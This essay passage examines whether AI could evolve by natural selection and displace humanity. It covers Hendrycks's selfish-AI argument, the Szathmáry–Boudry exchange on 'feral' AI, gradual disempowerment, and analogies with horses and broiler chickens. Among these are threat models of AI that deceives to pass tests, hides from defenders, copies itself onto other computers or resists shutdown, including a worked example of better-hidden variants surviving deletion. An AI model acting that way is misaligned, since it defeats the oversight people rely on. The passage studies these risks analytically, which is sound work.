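In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection can act on AI systems while people still do the copying. He says AI meets the three usual conditions: systems differ, new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and training data, and some become much more widespread than others. He adds that selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything.

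In one of his examples, one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has and a few more, so it should earn slightly more on average. Other firms copy whatever earns more, so AI that is willing to break the law spreads, although hardly anybody wanted it. Competition also pushes firms to check their AI less often and let it decide more, because checking takes time. Eventually AI systems would design their own successors, and the original developers' intentions would have very little influence.

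Hendrycks also considers whether AI might keep people around because varied groups often make better decisions than uniform ones. He thinks this reason would apply only at first, and compares keeping humans involved after that to adding toddlers to a jury, which makes it more varied but no wiser. Evans and colleagues, who expect AI to stay entangled with people, need to answer this argument.

However, Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is too broad to support his conclusion. He says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, but a combine harvester would also count as selfish by that standard. An AI could be selfish in this sense without deceiving its owners or resisting being switched off. To show that AIs would do these things, he needs the stronger claim that deceptive and power-seeking systems will win more customers than honest ones, which depends on how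 well customers can tell them apart.

### Evolvable AI

Eörs Szathmáry, who drew up the 1995 list of major transitions with John Maynard Smith, has reached a conclusion similar to Hendrycks's. In April 2026 he published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS* with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The abstract, reprinted by the Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

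They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common.

Researchers already breed software routinely. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes AutoML-Zero, in which researchers bred short programs out of basic mathematical operations until some core ideas of machine learning re-emerged. The paper's example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no other goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the computationally demanding copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours.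 The hosts evolved resistance, other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, and when cooperative programs appeared, cheats invaded them. Like the soup of tapes that Agüera y Arcas studies, Tierra had a fixed amount of memory, so a program could spread only by displacing others.

Szathmáry and his colleagues consider the breeder scenario less dangerous, but not safe. Farmers could breed cows for milk without making them better at escaping, but AI developers breed for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what allows people to control other animals. AI also wouldn't have to be more intelligent than us to do harm, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), the team argues that people and AI use some of the same resources,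 so an AI that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to live. Szathmáry warns there that if we fail to act, evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans".

Szathmáry, a founder of the major transitions framework, draws from it nearly the opposite of "everything persists". He and Agüera y Arcas agree that AI could be the next transition, but they compare it with different parts of the history of life. Agüera y Arcas looks at how bacteria fared after the complex cell arose, while Szathmáry looks at what replicators do to one another when they compete for the same things. The list of transitions doesn't show which comparison is better, because it covers how new individuals formed and not what happened to the lineages that did not become part of them. The examples they share also support both views. Szathmáry's paper cites the rise of oxygen,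 which bacteria survived as a group, though many of their lineages probably did not.

#### Why partial control can fail

The three researchers also warn that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a self-copying AI is loose on a million computers and each copy turns into ten every week. Defenders then delete 95 percent of the copies, so the total halves each week (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). But one of the original million copies is a variant that hides better. Defenders find only 80 percent of its descendants, so their number doubles each week (10 × 0.2 = 2).

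| | Ordinary copies | Better-hidden variants |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| After 10 weeks | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| After 20 weeks | about 1 | about 1,000,000 |

After ten weeks the defenders have removed 99.8 percent of the problem and could easily think they had won. Deleting just over 90 percent of every variant would be enough to make them all dwindle, but the defenders would have to do this even to variants they had never seen.

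#### Whether it is a transition yet

According to The Brighter Side of News, Szathmáry and his colleagues name two thresholds that AI has not crossed. People still maintain the machines it runs on, and limits on how companies deploy it still prevent open-ended evolution. The paper also points to trends such as growing complexity and teams of agents that act as units. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks replies that similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition, though a lasting symbiosis of humans and machines would definitely count as one. The theory therefore allows for both Rainey's composites and Szathmáry's successors, and we can't tell from the theory alone which to expect.

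### Dogs, cats and AI

In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and people kill or stop breeding dogs that attack them. As a result, many breeds are gentle and obedient, not selfish in Hendrycks's sense. The traits that selection produces depend on who controls reproduction and what they want.

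Boudry and Friederich argue that culture and technology can be more or less Darwinian, and they put AI well towards the less Darwinian end. Developers choose which changes to try, borrow ideas from rival systems and decide which versions to release. Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to weed out systems that seem deceptive or power-seeking. They answer the worry about competition by pointing to aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines with bad records and regulators enforce standards. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AI to kill.

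However, they agree with Hendrycks that if AI "goes feral" and reproduces without human supervision, many generations of competition could produce AI that fights for resources and resists being switched off.

Domestication is less secure than this argument needs it to be. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that most house cats choose their own mates. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others, and that the usual picture of a species under human control leaves out much of how domestication happened. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that have returned to the wild, reports that their return sometimes greatly frustrates people. If we can't say exactly when a cat is under human control, it may also be hard to notice when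 an AI has escaped that control.

Boudry and Friederich close their paper by suggesting that a superintelligent AI would plan its own development and would have no reason to submit to blind selection. This may well be right, and it removes one reason to expect selfish AI. But humans would then no longer direct the AI's development as breeders do, and a successor that designs itself could replace people just as thoroughly as one that evolved by competition.

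### The exchange in *PNAS*

Szathmáry and his colleagues had criticised the comparison with domestication, and Boudry answered in a *PNAS* commentary. He made the same case at greater length in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He welcomes the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, which is close to his own, but objects that nothing in current AI research comes near an ecosystem.

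The main test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves programs for writing software. It takes one program from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, tests the result and builds on the versions that do well. Szathmáry and his colleagues see this as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that people picked the software bugs and coding exercises used as tests, so people still decide what survives. He is right about this system, but it may not be a very long step from here to a system that sets its own tests.

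They also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Because thousands of people copy and change these models, Szathmáry and his colleagues think the situation looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that farming was always like this, since countless farmers produced the crops of medieval Europe with no central plan. He sees someone who trains an AI to write spam as a breeder with bad intentions. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about today's AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent may be able to write and run software.

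Boudry nevertheless thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually get loose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he admits an exception, since humans helped drive several kinds of large mammals extinct. Of his examples, this is the closest to what Szathmáry fears, a newcomer much more intelligent than the residents. Boudry answers that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI on our side. We would then depend on machines for protection as well as work.

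In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even careful breeding can go wrong. Developers judge a complex AI by its behaviour, so they can miss rare failures. Suppose an AI fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses. A company that tests it 10,000 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure, but if customers then use the AI a million times a day, it will fail about ten times daily.

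Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which AI broke into computers to copy itself. They grant that this ability did not evolve, but they think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. It also partly meets the old objection that computers can't replicate without human help, although people still supply the hardware and electricity. Since the worst outcome is the collapse of human society, they argue that governments should act before the danger is certain.

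In the rejoinder *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to tens of thousands of early deaths from burning fossil fuels instead. On testing, he says breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is true, but a breeder's mistake affected one litter, whereas an AI company can copy its mistake to millions of customers in a day.

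He also denies that language models really deceive. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more young if the mimicry works, but when a model already in use fools someone, this has no effect on how many copies of it there will be. That may hold for a single conversation. It is less convincing for development as a whole, because developers keep and build on models that score well on tests, and a model could score well through deception.

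By the end of the exchange, both sides think that AI evolving freely in the open would be dangerous and that attempts to eradicate it could make it hardier. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides still disagree about how soon AI could evolve this way and whether people would survive it.

In a letter that followed on 10 July, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose replacing some of the intuition with measurement. Regulators would check whether an AI system can start new copies of itself, whether changes to its memory or tools persist in those copies, what produces the changes, what makes some versions spread, and which outside computers or machines it can reach. A system with all five properties would be capable of forming a lineage, whatever its developers called it. Regulators could apply this test before philosophers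 agree on what counts as domestication.

### Replacement without reproduction

People could also lose their place to AI that never reproduces. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. This need gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population healthy and educated. If AI took over most of these roles, that reason would weaken. Voting and consumer choice could weaken too, since people without wages have less to spend and officials might rely on AI for most of their decisions. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or the AI wanting anything.

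Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments rely less on taxing workers. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues that such governments lose their incentive to look after their people. It exaggerates when it says that most citizens of countries like Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many of them live comfortably on shared oil revenue but have little say in how they are governed. If these countries are any guide, people whom the state doesn't need may still get an income, but only as long as their rulers choose to pay it.

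The change might not look like replacement at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. Such teams could look like a successful merger until the AI does better without its human partners.

#### American horses

Horses went through something similar. In the nineteenth century, railways increased the demand for horses, because people and goods still had to get to and from the station. American cities relied on horses so heavily that when influenza struck them in 1872, deliveries stopped and firemen in Boston had to pull their own engines. In 1915, American farms had about 21 million horses and 5 million mules, and their feed took up roughly a quarter of the country's cropland.

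Farmers owned about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.7 million in 1960. By then only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms, almost 90 percent fewer than 45 years earlier. Many horses went to slaughter, but farmers also stopped breeding them and so did not replace those that died. The average decline was less than 5 percent a year, which a farmer might hardly have noticed from one year to the next.

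Horses were working parts of a larger system, and blacksmiths, oat growers and many others depended on them. Tractors still replaced them, because engineers built tractors separately and farmers could adopt them one farm at a time. This replacement did not require tractors to reproduce or be selfish.

Economists sometimes answer such comparisons by pointing out that people will always have something to trade. Even if machines are better at every job, it can be more profitable to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave the other jobs to people. The argument is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on what those jobs pay. In 1950 a horse could still pull a plough, but on most farms its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed and the land that grew it.

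The United States still has several million horses, mostly for riding and sport, so the premise that earlier forms persist holds for the species. Anyone who uses this example to reassure workers should also mention that most roles for horses disappeared within one human lifetime.

#### How people differ from horses

The differences between people and horses are large. Horses owned nothing, so they got none of the money that tractors saved, but people own land, houses and shares, and someone who owns part of a machine can live on what it earns. People can also vote to tax AI and share the proceeds, and *Position* urges governments to pass such a tax while they still have reasons to listen. People design the system too, and can keep some roles for humans even where a machine would be cheaper. Finally, people choose whether to have children, while farmers controlled how many foals were born.

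Many people already live well without being needed for work. Governments in many countries treat pensioners rather generously, for example, but pensioners vote in large numbers, and nearly every worker expects to become one.

These differences make a collapse like that of the horses unlikely while they last, but they depend on institutions. A share certificate is worth something only if courts enforce it, and a vote matters only if officials act on the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of influence. Many people also own very little, so if property were the only protection, they would be in much the same position as the horses.

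The process might still stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because voters who were losing their jobs would have good reason to interrupt that progress while they still could.

### Conditions for keeping people or replacing them

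A larger system is most likely to keep people as working parts if it can't continue without them, has no better substitute and reproduces together with them. These same conditions make mergers last in biology. Mitochondria came close to meeting them, but in cicadas a fungus has often replaced the bacterium *Hodgkinia*.

People meet these conditions only in part. AI still depends on us for electricity, chips and repairs, but companies have good commercial reasons to automate that work too. AI doesn't need our children in order to produce its next version. Any remaining dependence will be on a specific job, which engineers can study and try to automate.

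Replacement becomes more likely if AI can copy itself and change outside human control, because selection would then favour whatever spreads, even if it displaces people. It also becomes more likely if people remain in charge but a few of them own the machines and no longer need anyone else. Rules against self-replicating agents would address only the first danger. The second calls for ordinary political measures, such as taxes, wider ownership and votes that still count.

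People could also survive without being part of anything larger, as most bacteria do. AI and its owners wouldn't need to find us useful, but they would have to leave us enough land, energy and food. Bacteria can live almost anywhere on almost anything, whereas people need farmland and a steady supply of power, and a growing machine economy might need both.

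## The value of surviving as a part

Farmed chickens have no trouble getting land, energy or food, because people supply all three. Under the value premise, lasting as part of a larger system is enough to make a life good. If that were true, farmed chickens would have some of the best lives of any animal.

### Farmed chickens

*The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of chickens alive in 2016 at 22.7 billion. The most numerous wild bird, the red-billed quelea, numbers about 1.5 billion. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) reports that people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, and chickens were by far the largest group.

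Most of these were broilers, which farmers raise for meat. A broiler lives for five to seven weeks, often in a shed with tens of thousands of others. Its wild ancestor, the red jungle fowl, lives for 3 to 11 years in captivity. Breeders have made broilers grow so fast that their legs, hearts and lungs can't keep up, and many go lame. In one study that Bennett and colleagues cite, raising the birds to nine weeks instead of five increased their death rate sevenfold.

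Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* reports estimates of how long broiler chickens spend in pain. A fast-growing broiler reaches 2.5 kilograms in 42 days and a slower-growing one in 57. The slower-growing bird lives longer but spends about 80 percent less time in excruciating pain and 67 percent less in disabling pain, mostly because it is less often lame. The parents of fast-growing broilers must live long enough to breed, so some producers feed them only every other day to stop them becoming obese.

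These estimates are rough and leave out whatever pleasures a chicken has, so they don't establish whether its life is worth living. But they do show why we can't judge how well chickens live from their numbers alone. If a farmer replaced 50,000 fast-growing birds with 50,000 slower-growing ones, the population would be the same, but each bird would suffer much less. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Industrial farming is one of the worst crimes in history*, likewise contrasts the success of chickens, cows and pigs as species with the suffering of each animal.

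The welfare of a population's members matters more when the population is large, whether they are doing well or badly. Ten billion good lives may be better than one billion, but ten billion miserable lives are surely worse than one billion miserable ones. In the "Naturalistic Ethics" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore wrote that a small amount of very pleasant life could contain more pleasure than a huge amount of life only just worth living.

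People breed chickens to eat them, and a future civilisation is unlikely to want humans for that. Many pet dogs are also parts of a human system, and they live rather well. Whether being a part is bad depends on what the larger system uses the part for, and on whether anyone with power over the part cares how it feels.

### What would have to survive

People who hope that humanity will survive may be hoping for different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between the biological survival of people, the survival of a capable civilisation, and people's influence over their own future. It adds that a species could disappear without humanity's future being destroyed, if descendants or other successors carried on its civilisation. Imaginary cases may help show which of these people want.

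*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes the suggestion that AI-led space missions could preserve something of humanity after everyone on Earth has died, by carrying human DNA as a time capsule. But the DNA is only a stored chemical unless someone grows people from it. Bacteria and yeast in factories already carry the human gene for insulin, and few people would find it comforting that this gene would survive if everyone died tonight.

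Suppose the spacecraft also carries machines that play our music and discuss our novels. If the machines feel nothing, the music has no audience. Most of us would much prefer a future where people on a planet have lost every book and recording but are healthy and tell each other stories in the evening. We would expect those people to create a new culture. The choice would be harder if the machines had experiences, because they would then be more like our heirs.

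Keeping people alive may not be enough either. Imagine ten thousand people in a reserve run by machines. They eat well and are rarely ill, but the machines choose their work, their partners and how many children they have. *Homo sapiens* has survived, and this is better than extinction, but hardly anyone would call it a success. Many of the residents would accept a somewhat shorter life in exchange for governing themselves and being free to leave. Still, survival can't just mean having freedom, because medieval serfs had very little of it and humanity still survived.

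In one possible future, no people are left, but our successors are kind, honest and capable of happiness. In another, our biological descendants spread across the galaxy and are cruel to everyone they meet. Someone who prefers the first future cares more about values than about the species. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes "AI successionists", some of whom oppose tormenting or destroying people but are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. Values also change while the species stays the same. Most ancient Romans accepted slavery as normal, so if humanity's survival required fixed values, the humanity of their time would not have survived.

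Most people who hope humanity will survive probably want there to be living people who have good lives and some control over their lives. The evidence from the history of life is strongest for the survival of genes and other parts, which people seem to care about least.

### Bostrom's uninhabited society

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how intelligent life might become ever more complex and productive while losing everything that makes it worth having. He was arguing against the optimistic view that evolution, having produced humans from microbes, will go on producing better things. Our past might have been lucky, he pointed out, and even a real trend can end. His first scenario goes roughly as follows:

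1. People learn to run human minds as software. Such a mind can copy itself quickly, so selection among minds no longer has to wait for children to grow up.
2. Each copy needs computing power, which costs money, so the minds that earn most can make the most copies.
3. Minds come to be made of modules with standard connections. A mind can then hire a better module for arithmetic or language instead of using its own.
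4. Minds that hire the most efficient modules outcompete those that insist on doing their own thinking.
5. In the end there are no whole minds left, only modules that exchange services, and possibly nothing that is conscious.

In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this sort of society "a Disneyland without children". Such a society could satisfy the rest of the incorporation argument, because parts of human minds would persist as components of something more complex. Cells in bodies also lost parts that other cells had made unnecessary, but none of those parts was a person.

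In the second scenario, whole conscious minds survive but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests that humour, art and dancing evolved partly because they are hard-to-fake signs of a person's abilities, much as a peacock's tail is a sign of its health. If minds could inspect one another's abilities directly, they would no longer need such displays, and minds that gave up the displays would have more time to earn.

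Even a small growth advantage would eventually let one group far outnumber another. Suppose that minds that only work increase by 5 percent a year, and minds that also enjoy themselves increase by 4 percent. If the two groups start out equal, the second makes up less than 1 percent of the total after 500 years. If there were room for everyone, the second group would still have grown enormously in number. But if computing power were scarce, its members would need secure property rights to avoid being displaced.

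Bostrom presents these as possibilities, not forecasts, and both depend on facts nobody knows. If flexible intelligence requires consciousness, competition would preserve consciousness. Minds that worked all the time might also enjoy the work. In the passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom warns against projecting our own feelings onto such minds. You might be miserable working constantly and never seeing your family again, but a mind that had evolved for that life might not be.

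Bostrom proposes coordination through a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a dictatorship. It might tax minds that only work, subsidise the others or limit copying. In the example above, a tax that reduced the first group's growth to 4 percent would keep the two groups in balance. But if one country refused to collect it, the first group would keep growing at 5 percent there and eventually outnumber the rest, so he thinks the policy would have to be global. A power that could enforce such a policy everywhere could also do great harm, with no rival to stop it.

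The singleton would have to decide which lives were worth protecting before it could set the tax. Knowing which minds reproduce fastest wouldn't help it decide.

### From what happens to what is good

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality go from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. The same step is missing when someone argues that we should welcome surviving inside later forms of life because earlier forms survived that way.

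Hume compares a sapling that grows from an oak's acorn and kills the oak with a child who murders a parent. Both destroy the source of their own life, but we blame only the child. So the bare fact that offspring destroyed its parent can't be what makes the murder wrong. Similarly, someone could know exactly how our successors had treated us and still need a further reason to call the outcome good or bad.

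T. H. Huxley applied this reasoning to evolution in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). The "fittest" organisms, he explained, are only those best suited to the conditions. If the climate became cold enough, they might be lichens and microscopic algae. He added that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. Huxley thought that societies improve by resisting the struggle for existence, so that as many people as possible can survive.

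Huxley's conclusion doesn't depend on nature being violent. Agüera y Arcas would object that nature involves much more than struggle, as the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin had already argued in *Mutual Aid* (1902), which gives many examples of animals helping one another. They have a point, but even if cooperation were the rule everywhere, we would still need a reason to think a particular case of it was good, since members of a criminal gang also cooperate. A society based on "social symbiogenesis" sounds far more pleasant than one based on social Darwinism, but we can't justify either by appealing to nature.

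Moore criticised Herbert Spencer for inferring "better" from "more evolved". He allowed that evolution might have been an improvement, but said we could know this only if we already had some idea of what was good. He also pointed out that the laws that produced human beings could, under other conditions, produce our extinction. He granted only that the theory of evolution might help us find out what we can achieve and how.

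That modest role is still useful. At the end of the conversation that Bratton and Agüera y Arcas published, Agüera y Arcas says he hopes that a better understanding of nature will relieve some "misfounded anxieties". If you fear AI only because you think stronger forms of life always destroy weaker ones, the survival of bacteria is a good reason to be less afraid. Accepting that reason doesn't require deriving values from facts. But by the same reasoning, anyone reassured by mitochondria also has cause to worry about broiler chickens, which survive in huge numbers but live badly.

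Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey have suggested that humans and AI could merge. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes Hochberg as saying that such a change would not be "necessarily threatening", because many past transitions reduced autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. He is right that it needn't be a threat, but stability mainly benefits the organisation. A prison can be very stable without being good for its prisoners. Members can gain too. People who depend on a water company are generally healthier than people who drink from a dirty river, but they benefit from the clean water, not from the company's complexity.

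### Consent and the power to leave

People often give up independence willingly. A villager who moves to a city stops growing food and relies on thousands of strangers. In London around 1700, burials outnumbered baptisms, so the city grew only because newcomers kept arriving. Many of them must have known the city was unhealthy, but came anyway for better wages or to get away from their families. Cells never had such a choice, because their ancestors became parts of a body through mutation and selection.

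A person's willingness to join something is some evidence that it will be good for them, because they usually know more about their own life than anyone else does. Being able to leave then helps keep it good. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation and complaining to it, and argued that managers are more likely to listen to complaints from people who might leave.

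Suppose a job is worth 100 to a worker whose next best option is worth 95. If the employer makes the job worse by more than 5, she will leave. If she has let her other skills lapse and her next best option is worth only 40, the employer can take away almost 60 before she has any reason to leave. The job may be equally pleasant in both cases at first, but in the second she depends much more on the employer's goodwill.

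Broilers are an extreme case of this. Bennett and colleagues conclude that they can't live without intensive human care, so they wouldn't survive if released. The first domestic chickens could presumably have gone back to living in the forest, where red jungle fowl still live.

Consent means little when leaving is impossible. Hume made this point in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), against the claim that people agree to their government by staying in the country. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no real choice about staying. He compared the claim to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

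People could lose the power to leave an AI system without making one big decision to give it up. Someone might let an assistant handle their diary, then their letters and then their money, and be happy with each step, but eventually find they could no longer manage alone. Leaving also gets harder when everyone else stays. You can give up your phone today, but your bank and your children's school may assume you have one.

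A successionist may be content to make way for machines, but has no right to accept this for other people. Children born into a larger whole would not have agreed to join it either. To give them a real choice as adults, someone would have to maintain the land, skills and institutions that people need to live outside it. This would be expensive, and it would look like waste as long as few people left. Under the kind of competition Bostrom describes, it would probably be among the first things cut unless people deliberately paid to keep it.
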